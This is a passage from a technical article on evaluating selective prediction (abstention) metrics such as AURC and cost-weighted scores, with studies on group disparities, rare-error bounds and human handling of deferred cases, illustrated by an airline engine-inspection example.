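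*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar design for classifiers and text generators. It also objects that AURC ignores the size of the stated uncertainty, and averages the penalty over fees. Its weight is proportional to $\lambda^{n-1}$, where the user chooses $n$. A smaller $n$ puts more weight on low fees and increases the penalty for confident errors. With many possible answers and $n=0$, the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 if the stated chance of error was 1%, and 2.4 if it was 10%. With $n=1$, the penalties are 1.98 and 1.81.

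They recommend $n=0$ where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. Schneider and colleagues criticise the logarithmic score for favouring low fees, and $n=0$ also favours them, though less steeply. Each position is reasonable for some users. An inspection may well cost a tiny fraction of what an engine failure does, in which case low fees are realistic. But a metric dominated by fees near zero mostly tests a situation in which the airline could inspect everything at little cost.

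### Ten models on five data sets

Schneider and colleagues tested how well each score predicts decision costs. They trained ten regression models, including linear regression, random forests, several neural networks and an ensemble, on five public data sets. They repeated five-fold cross-validation with 100 splits. Each time, they ranked the models by every score and by decision costs at five fees drawn from the Beta distribution.

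They compared rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of pairs in the same order, so a $\tau$ of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs. The paper incorrectly states 80%. The table gives the medians.

| Data | AURC | Logarithmic score | Squared error | Cost-weighted metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
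| Air quality | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Car fuel consumption | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Power plant output | −0.01 | −0.27 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| Wine quality | −0.10 | −0.48 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

AURC was almost as good as the new metric on the energy data but close to useless on three of the other datasets. Formal alignment isn't enough to ensure that a metric orders models correctly. The logarithmic score is aligned under its own weighting, but it ordered only about a quarter of the model pairs correctly on the wine data, because the fees in the test were very different from the ones it weights most heavily.

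The comparison strongly favored the new metric, because the metric averages costs over the same distribution that supplied the test fees and uses the same test cases. Schneider and colleagues checked the effect of the shared distribution by raising the most likely fee from 10% of the outcome variance to 20%, 50% and 90%. Agreement fell only slightly, and the metric stayed among the best. Squared error improved as the fees rose, as the theory predicts. They didn't test whether a ranking on one data set predicts costs on another, which is how people usually use a benchmark.

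The test also puts AURC at a disadvantage by comparing each model's predicted variance directly with the fee. A model that ranks its errors well but predicts variances on the wrong scale therefore gets a high cost. A threshold set on held-out data could fix much of this, but the experiment doesn't show how AURC would have done if every model had been given one.

### A wind farm that doesn't abstain

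Schneider and colleagues also tried the metrics on real payoffs. Their first case is a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead, using a bidding rule from Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2025), in *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme*. If the farm bids $b$ and produces $E$, it earns

$$p_{\text{day}}\,b + p_{\text{bal}}\,(E-b),$$

where $p_{\text{day}}$ is the day-ahead price and $p_{\text{bal}}$ is the balancing price, at which the grid settles any surplus or shortfall.

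This is linear in the bid, so the most profitable bid is either the farm's full capacity or zero, depending on which price the farm expects to be higher. Bruninx and colleagues restrict the bid by capping the expected squared gap between bid and production at $\alpha$. The farm then bids $\mu + \Delta$ or $\mu - \Delta$, within the limits of zero and full capacity, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the forecast's mean and variance and $\Delta = \sqrt{\alpha - \sigma^2}$.

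Schneider and colleagues treat a bid of zero as abstention and say that the farm abstains when the forecast is too uncertain. But in the formula, for a fixed $\alpha$, a higher variance makes $\Delta$ smaller and moves the bid toward the forecast rather than toward zero.

In their version, the variance appears to drop out altogether. They set $\alpha$ 1% of the way from its lowest value, $\sigma^2$, to its highest, $\sigma^2 + (\beta-\mu)^2$, where $\beta$ is the farm's capacity. Substituting this gives

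$$\Delta = \sqrt{\sigma^2 + 0.01(\beta-\mu)^2 - \sigma^2} = 0.1(\beta-\mu).$$

If the code follows the published formulas, two models with the same mean forecast produce the same bid regardless of their uncertainty. A zero bid then means that the forecast was below an eleventh of capacity and the balancing price was expected to be higher.

The payoff doesn't reward accurate forecasts either. Suppose the capacity is 100 MWh an hour, the day-ahead price is 80 euros and the balancing price is 50. One model forecasts 40 MWh, which is what the farm produces, and bids 46. Another forecasts 60 and bids 64. The accurate model earns 3,380 euros and the inaccurate one 3,920, because each extra megawatt-hour in the bid is sold at 80 euros and bought back at 50.

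The results would be weak evidence even without these problems, because they come from one Belgian wind farm and one test month, December 2024, with 100 bootstrap samples of its 31 days.

| Score | Median $\tau$ with payoff | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | −0.07 | −0.42 to 0.38 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| First cost-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second cost-weighted metric | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

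Ten models make 45 pairs, so AURC ranked about 21 of them in the same order as the payoff, and the new metrics about 26. Schneider and colleagues describe the new metrics' agreement as stable and positive, but both ranges include zero. It is also unclear which metrics these are, because the columns are labelled as the two classification metrics but forecasting wind power is a regression task. The appendix doesn't explain the mismatch, but the columns probably show the regression versions under the wrong names. Either way, the case provides almost no evidence about the value of abstaining on uncertain predictions.

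The two lending cases match their metrics better. In the first, a bank loses 75% of the credit line when a customer defaults and loses the profit from any good customer it turns away, so the costs differ between customers. Averaged over two data sets, the metric for yes-or-no decisions agreed best with the bank's results, even though the real costs in one data set were far from the assumed weighting.

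In the second scenario, an investor has 15,000 dollars and funds the most promising loans until the money runs out. The metric for picking a few cases from a large pool came second. Neither scenario involves abstention, because refusing a loan is a decision based on the prediction, not a request for someone else's opinion. The second scenario raises a different question, because the investor has a fixed budget and no price per case.

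### Price or capacity

A defender of risk-coverage curves can say that many organisations are like that investor. Suppose the airline employs enough inspectors for 40% of its engines and pays them whether they are busy or not. It then has no fee to compare with the variance and only has to choose which engines to inspect. The relevant number is the selective risk at 60% coverage, which is one point on the curve.

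The separability argument doesn't apply here, because whether an engine is inspected depends on how uncertain the predictions for the other engines are. AURC meets Schneider and colleagues' own definition for this family of decisions, since it is the average selective risk over all capacities with equal weights. They don't consider this family, and their fixed-capacity problem for regression is a different task, in which the goal is to pick the cases with the best outcomes.

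They would probably object to weighting all capacities equally, just as they object to the weights implied by the Brier score. That would be fair, because few airlines are as likely to inspect 5% of their engines as 95%. But the objection is about which capacities to include, and computing the area over a realistic range answers it.

Research on regression with abstention uses both descriptions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) starts from a price, and *Distributional regression with reject option* starts from a capped rejection rate. A price fits when the airline can buy as many inspections as it likes at about the same price, for instance from a contractor, and pays only for those it orders. If the inspectors are on the payroll and an unused slot saves nothing, a capacity fits better.

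Some airlines will have both their own inspectors and a contractor they can hire. They should give their own inspectors the engines with the most uncertain predictions, then hire the contractor for any others whose expected loss exceeds the fee.

The two descriptions lead to different behaviour when the fleet gets harder to predict. An airline that pays per inspection will order more inspections, if its uncertainty estimates rise along with the errors. An airline with a fixed inspection capacity will inspect as many engines as before and accept larger errors on the rest.

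Whether there is enough inspection capacity also depends on when doubtful engines arrive. Suppose ten engines arrive each day and four can be inspected. If eight doubtful engines arrive on Monday and none on Tuesday, four of them go without an inspection. A curve computed from all 20 engines together would not show this shortfall, because the two days have eight inspection slots in total.

The curve can also matter when abstaining has a price, provided the airline uses held-out engines to find the threshold that minimizes the total cost of errors and fees. If one measure's curve is lower at every coverage, its lowest cost is no higher than the other's at any fee. If the curves cross, the better measure depends on the fee. The table gives the lowest costs for measures P and Q in the five-engine example, with the threshold chosen on those same engines.

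| Inspection fee | Lowest cost, P | Lowest cost, Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Q is cheaper at fees below 2.5, and P is cheaper from 2.5 to 9. Above 9, using every prediction is cheapest, so the two measures cost the same. AURC ranks Q higher and AUGRC ranks P higher, but an airline that knows its fee can choose between P and Q without either metric.

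### Choosing a metric

1. **The fee is known.** Compute the average decision cost at that fee, using the rule that the system will use in practice. Compare it with the cost of inspecting everything and of inspecting nothing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does something similar for question answering. It fixes thresholds $\tau$ in advance and reports a utility of coverage times $(1 - \text{selective risk} - \tau)$, with an area for ranking quality only as a description. A system that answers 60% of questions with a 10% error rate scores 0.06 at $\tau = 0.8$. At $\tau = 0.95$ it scores −0.03, which is worse than never answering.

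2. **Only a range of fees is known.** Average the cost over that range, choose the weights before seeing the results, and repeat the comparison with different weights. A plot of cost against fee is also useful, because an average can hide a crossing.

3. **The capacity is known.** Compare selective risk at the matching coverage. If cases arrive in batches, rank them within batches of the same size. If the capacity varies, average over the coverages that are likely to occur.

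4. **Neither is known.** Plot selective risk against coverage and decision cost against fee. If one model is better throughout both plots, choose it. If not, report where the lines cross, so that users can find their own position. An organisation with records of what past forecasts were worth, but no formula for it, could instead learn a score from those records, as *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) proposes.

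## What do averages hide in safety-critical use?

Selective risk is an average over the answered inputs, so it can fall while predictions for one type of engine get worse, and it can be low even when one prediction is dangerously wrong. It also leaves out the rejected engines, which someone still has to assess.

### Rejection can make a minority worse off

Suppose 90% of the engines in the fleet are a standard type and 10% are a rare type, and the model's inputs don't include the type. Half the engines of each type vibrate strongly. Strong vibration makes a standard engine harder to predict and a rare one easier. The table gives expected squared errors.

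| | Standard type | Rare type | All engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak vibration | 100 | 1,600 | 250 |
| Strong vibration | 900 | 400 | 850 |
| Both | 500 | 1,000 | 550 |

If the model answers only for engines with weak vibration, the selective risk falls from 550 to 250, but the rare type's error rises from 1,000 to 1,600. Answering for these engines first is the best possible order given the model's inputs. If the airline added the engine type as an input, the model could answer for standard engines with weak vibration and rare ones with strong vibration. At the same coverage, the selective risk would be 130 and the rare type's error would be 400.

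Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found the same effect in classifiers, using five data sets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In one, the task is to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Many patients with fluid already have a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead and miss untreated patients.

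Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five data sets, but the results for the worst group varied. In classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the worst group's accuracy fell as the classifier abstained more. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

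Jones and colleagues give each prediction a margin, which equals its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes every prediction with a margin between −1 and 1. Suppose three groups have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1 and different means.

| Mean margin | Error rate, no rejection | Coverage at a threshold of 1 | Error rate at a threshold of 1 |
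|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 70% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 38% | 82% |

The first group's error rate falls to about an eighth of its original value, but the second group's falls only to slightly more than half. The third group's error rate rises because most of its confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, abstention raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

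They also compared each classifier with a reference that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. On all five data sets, the worst group did worse than under this reference. Their remedy is to train the network to minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Abstention then improved results for the worst group on every data set, at about the same rate as under the reference, although small gaps remained on two. The method needs group labels during training.

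### Equal errors at the start are not enough

That remedy works by making the groups' errors similar before any rejection. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (Shah, Bu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where this wouldn't help. The outcome is the sum of two inputs, $X_1$ and $X_2$, plus noise, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the noise is $0.1X_1 + 0.15X_2$ for the 90% majority and $0.1X_1 + 0.15(1-X_2)$ for the minority. The two groups already have the same average variance, 0.125.

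A measure that doesn't know the group can at best use the pooled variance,

$$0.9\,(0.1X_1 + 0.15X_2) + 0.1\,\big(0.1X_1 + 0.15(1-X_2)\big) = 0.1X_1 + 0.12X_2 + 0.015.$$

This and the majority's variance both rise with $X_2$, while the minority's variance falls. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors for a perfect predictor.

| Rule | Majority | Minority | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
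| Reject half by pooled variance | 0.082 | 0.140 | 0.088 |
| Reject half by $X_1$ alone | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Ignoring $X_2$ helps both groups, at the price of a somewhat higher overall error.

Shah and colleagues used real data to predict annual medical expenses for 1,000 people, about a third of them men. Their network rejected people whose estimated variance was above a threshold. As they lowered the threshold and the network rejected more people, the error among those remaining fell for women but rose for men. They therefore propose a criterion called monotonic selective risk, which requires that lowering the threshold never raises any group's mean squared error.

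A system meets this criterion if, in every group, the expected squared error at each score equals that score. Each group's selective risk is then its average score among the answered inputs, and lowering the threshold can't raise that average. This condition is calibration within each group, which is stricter than calibration over the whole population.

They built two training penalties that push a network towards this condition. One applies to networks that output a normal distribution, and the other applies to pairs of networks that predict the mean and variance separately. The table gives the area under each group's curve, averaged over five runs. The second data set records violent crime in American communities, and its minority group consists of communities where at least 20% of residents are Black.

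| Data and network | Minority, before | Minority, after | Majority, before | Majority, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expenses, normal output | 0.0442 | 0.0167 | 0.0342 | 0.0207 |
| Expenses, separate networks | 0.0175 | 0.0120 | 0.0129 | 0.0087 |
| Crime, normal output | 0.0345 | 0.0296 | 0.0040 | 0.0045 |
| Crime, separate networks | 0.0442 | 0.0375 | 0.0060 | 0.0082 |

The minority gained every time, but the evidence is limited. The expenses test set has only about 200 people. With separate networks and no penalty, rejection raised the error for both men and women, so in that case the penalty partly repaired a bad uncertainty measure. On the crime data, the majority lost a little, and the minority's area was still more than four times as large as the majority's.

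### Who gets an answer

A group can also be worse off because it gets fewer answers. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, studied this in three models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. They kept the predictions the same and compared two confidence scores, the score of the best-matching class and its lead over the runner-up.

The first data set shows water birds and land birds, some against the wrong background. At a target coverage of 80%, ranking by the lead left coverage for the least-answered group 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Ranking by the top score cut the gap to 4 to 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second data set, with 60 kinds of object in six settings, ranking by the top score raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points and narrowed the coverage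 gap much less.

Making a score worse can even out coverage across groups, because a random score rejects every group equally. Sahoo and colleagues therefore mixed the top score with random numbers and checked whether the top score did better on its own. For one model on the second data set, at least one mixture had both a smaller coverage gap and a lower error rate than the top score.

Coverage can differ between groups for good reason. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studies a system that predicts pupils' answers to mathematics questions. When the system abstained on 20% of cases overall, its abstention rate was nearly the same for each gender. The rate was 15% to 18% for the younger year groups and 22% to 29% for the older ones, probably because older pupils get harder questions. If the extra abstentions match extra errors, the system is working as intended, though it is still less useful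 for older pupils.

To see what an average hides, an airline can plot risk and coverage separately for each engine type, climate and workshop, using the one threshold that the system will apply to everyone, but the groups soon become too small for precise estimates. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model answered at least 25 of its images, and they attach an interval. Even with no errors in 25 images, their 95% interval would extend to 13%. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), an analysis of more than 250,000 critical-care admissions, only the broad group of heart patients was large enough for a statistically clear result. A smaller group of heart patients in one age range had a high estimate that was too uncertain to act on.

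*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) adds that researchers usually check only coarse groups, which can hide differences within those groups. The approach in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) is to reject predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. It explains the reason for each rejection to a human reviewer, who then has more cases to decide.

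### One dangerous error

Suppose two models each predict how many flights 100 engines have left. Model A overestimates every engine's remaining life by 25 flights. Model B overestimates it by 5 flights for 99 engines and by 245 flights for the other one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 625 | 625 |
| Mean absolute error | 25 | 7.4 |
| Error that 95% of predictions stay within | 25 | 5 |
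| Mean error of the worst 5% | 25 | 53 |
| Share overestimated by more than 100 flights | 0% | 1% |

Mean squared error doesn't distinguish the two models, and B does better in the next two rows, but B's one bad prediction could leave an engine in service long after it should have been removed. Squared error also ignores the direction of an error. Underestimating an engine's life by 245 flights wastes money on an early overhaul, but it counts the same as overestimating it by 245 flights.

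The bottom two rows measure the tail of the errors. The share beyond a safety limit is the easiest to use because, as in the SGR example, each error either exceeds the limit or doesn't. The airline can therefore plot the share against coverage and bound it with the binomial formula. The mean of the worst 5% also reflects how far beyond the limit the errors go, but with 100 engines it averages only five errors.

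To reduce the share of errors beyond the limit, the airline should first reject the engines whose errors are most likely to exceed it, which may not be the engines with the highest variance. If errors for one engine type are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 40 flights, the expected squared error is 1,600 and the chance of overestimating by more than 100 flights is 0.6%. If predictions for another type are exact 98% of the time and 150 flights too high otherwise, the expected squared error is only 450, but the chance of overestimating by more than 100 flights is 2%.

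### How many cases a rare event takes

Suppose the airline sees no dangerous overestimate among $n$ answered engines. If the true rate is $p$ and the engines are independent, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a test has 1,000 answered engines and no dangerous errors, the true error rate could still be 0.3%. An airline that acts on 20,000 predictions a year could therefore have 60 dangerous errors annually, and that would be consistent with its test. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the airline needs 30,000 answered engines with no dangerous errors, which means testing 50,000 at 60% coverage. A single dangerous error in the test raises the bound to about $4.7/n$ for $n$ answered engines, so the airline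 would need about 47,000.

A good model can easily fail such a test. If its true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the allowed rate, the chance of seeing no event in 30,000 engines is 22%. For a 90% chance of passing, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000.

As with SGR, the cases must be independent and come from the conditions of use. If the 1,000 readings come from only 50 engines, the effective number of independent cases may be close to 50, which would put the bound close to 6%.

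Testing only the cases where dangerous errors are likely can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose engineers have good reason to think that nearly all dangerous errors occur on very hot routes, which make up 1% of the answered cases. If they test 300 hot-route engines and find no dangerous errors, the rate on those routes is at most 1%, so hot routes contribute at most 1 in 10,000 to the overall rate. This takes a hundredth of the engines that testing across all routes would need, but the result is reliable only if the engineers are right to ignore the other 99% of cases.

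### What happens to the rejected cases

Generalised risk gives a rejected engine a loss of zero, and Chow's rule gives it a fixed price. In practice an inspector estimates its remaining life and can be wrong. If the coverage is $c$, the loss of the whole system is

$$c \times \text{selective risk} + (1-c) \times \text{inspectors' loss on the rejected engines}.$$

In the earlier fleet, five equally common groups have expected squared errors from 100 to 2,500, and the model alone has a mean loss of 1,100. If it answers only for the three easiest groups, its selective risk is 467, and its mean loss on the other two would have been 2,050. If the inspectors' mean squared error over the whole fleet is 1,000, using that figure for the rejected engines gives a system loss of 680. But if the hard engines are also hard for people, and the inspectors' loss on them is 2,500, the system loss is 1,280,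 which is worse than never abstaining. Abstention lowers the system loss only if the inspectors' mean squared error on the rejected engines is below 2,050.

*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people judge wildlife camera photographs that a model defers to them. The system filtered out pictures with no animal in them and deferred the doubtful 1% to people. On the data used to tune it, individual volunteers had been right 96% of the time. In the experiment, 198 people recruited online judged 80 deferred pictures, chosen so that the model was right on half of them. Their accuracy was about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. On pictures that the model got wrong, people who didn't see its prediction did no better than chance.

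The participants had little training, so experts might do better. But the comparison shows why a person's average accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy on the cases where a model abstains.

What people are told about the model's output also affects their accuracy. With no message, participants were right on 58.4% of the pictures. When they were told only that the model had deferred, this rose to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked harder. Adding the model's prediction to that message brought accuracy back to about 59%. When they saw a wrong prediction without the deferral message, their accuracy dropped to 41.9%.

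### A trial with clinicians

The warning didn't help in a more recent experiment. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians how they would treat patients with acute respiratory failure, based on written case descriptions. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, so each case required three yes-or-no decisions. The clinicians worked through the first three cases alone. In the next six, one group saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced predictions likely to do harm with a note that the model deferred to the clinician.

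The table covers the decisions for which the system would withhold a prediction.

| | Accuracy | Unneeded treatments | Missed treatments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

(The second and third columns are the shares of patients without and with the condition.)

Withholding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. The difference between 55% and 62% accuracy could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though all of them had confirmed that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may instead have drawn attention to the other conditions.

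The rejection rule in this experiment was far better than any real one. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were right. A risk-coverage curve for such a system would be almost ideal, yet the clinicians still missed more treatments than when they worked alone. The cases without a model always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the increase. Clinicians who had used such tools before showed hardly any rise in missed treatments, but the study was too small to test that difference.

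Both experiments involve yes-or-no judgments. An inspector who has to estimate a number, such as a count of flights, might react differently, for example by choosing a cautious round figure whenever the model abstains.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine how abstention can affect some groups more than others. If a bank's model is less certain about applicants from a group with short credit histories, those applicants more often go to a loan officer working without the model. They wait longer and depend more on which officer they get, and the officer can't predict outcomes any better than the model can. From an analysis of British equality law, Sargeant and colleagues conclude that showing the uncertain prediction with a warning is legally safer than withholding it. They leave open whether showing the prediction improves decisions, and in the wildlife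 experiment this was the worse option.

### Good curves and what they hand over

A system can have a good risk-coverage curve and still defer the cases where doctors might most want help. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* scores each predicted tumour outline by its overlap with the true one, from 0 to 1. The main model's AURC was 0.456, compared with 0.436 for the oracle and 0.633 for random deferral, which gives a normalised AURC of about 0.10. At 70% coverage, mean overlap on the remaining cases rose from 0.37 to 0.52. But the 35 deferred cases had a median tumour volume of 1.9 millilitres, and in 22 of them the model had found no tumour, so doctors would be left with the small tumours.

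In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, accuracy on images of the digestive tract rose from 68% to 85% when the system kept only the quarter of its predictions it was most confident in. The gain came mainly from recognising normal cases better. The system still missed 39% of the abnormal cases it kept. The reported rates imply that, out of every 100 abnormal cases, it would detect about 13, miss about 8 and pass the other 79 to an expert.

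Counting over all cases shows what accuracy on the accepted cases can hide. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of students who may drop out of a course, reports both accuracy on the accepted cases and the share of all withdrawals that the system catches, including withdrawals among students for whom it abstained.

Such counts still don't show what the expert does with the other 79 cases. To find out, the airline needs a trial of the whole workflow. It could assign engines at random to inspectors working alone, to a model that always answers, and to a model that abstains, and compare errors and delays over all the engines in each arm. It would have to follow the engines until overhaul to find their true lives. It should also vary what the inspectors see, because the wording of a deferral can change the result.

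### What a safety argument would need

A trial of a few hundred engines can compare average errors, but it is far too small to measure a rate of 1 in 10,000. A safety argument therefore has to combine evidence from several places. For the airline, the rate of dangerous overestimates is the sum of two parts, one from the model and one from the inspectors. Suppose the model answers for 60% of the engines with a dangerous error on 1 in 10,000 of them, and the inspectors make one on 1 in 1,000 of the rest. The total is

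$$0.6 \times 0.0001 + 0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.00046.$$

The inspectors account for 87% of the total, so even a perfect model would lower it by only 13%. The airline should therefore first look at how its inspectors handle the rejected engines.

Besides the risk-coverage curve, the argument would need:

- a safety limit for the prediction error, chosen from what the engine can tolerate before anyone sees the results
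- an upper bound on how often answered predictions exceed that limit, at the threshold the airline will use, from engines that played no part in choosing it
- the same bound for each engine type and operating condition that matters
- the inspectors' error rate and delay on engines that the model rejected, measured while they work with the model
- a plan for when more engines are rejected than the inspectors can handle, such as grounding the excess
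- regular inspection of a random sample of answered engines, because a dangerous overestimate may otherwise come to light only when the engine fails
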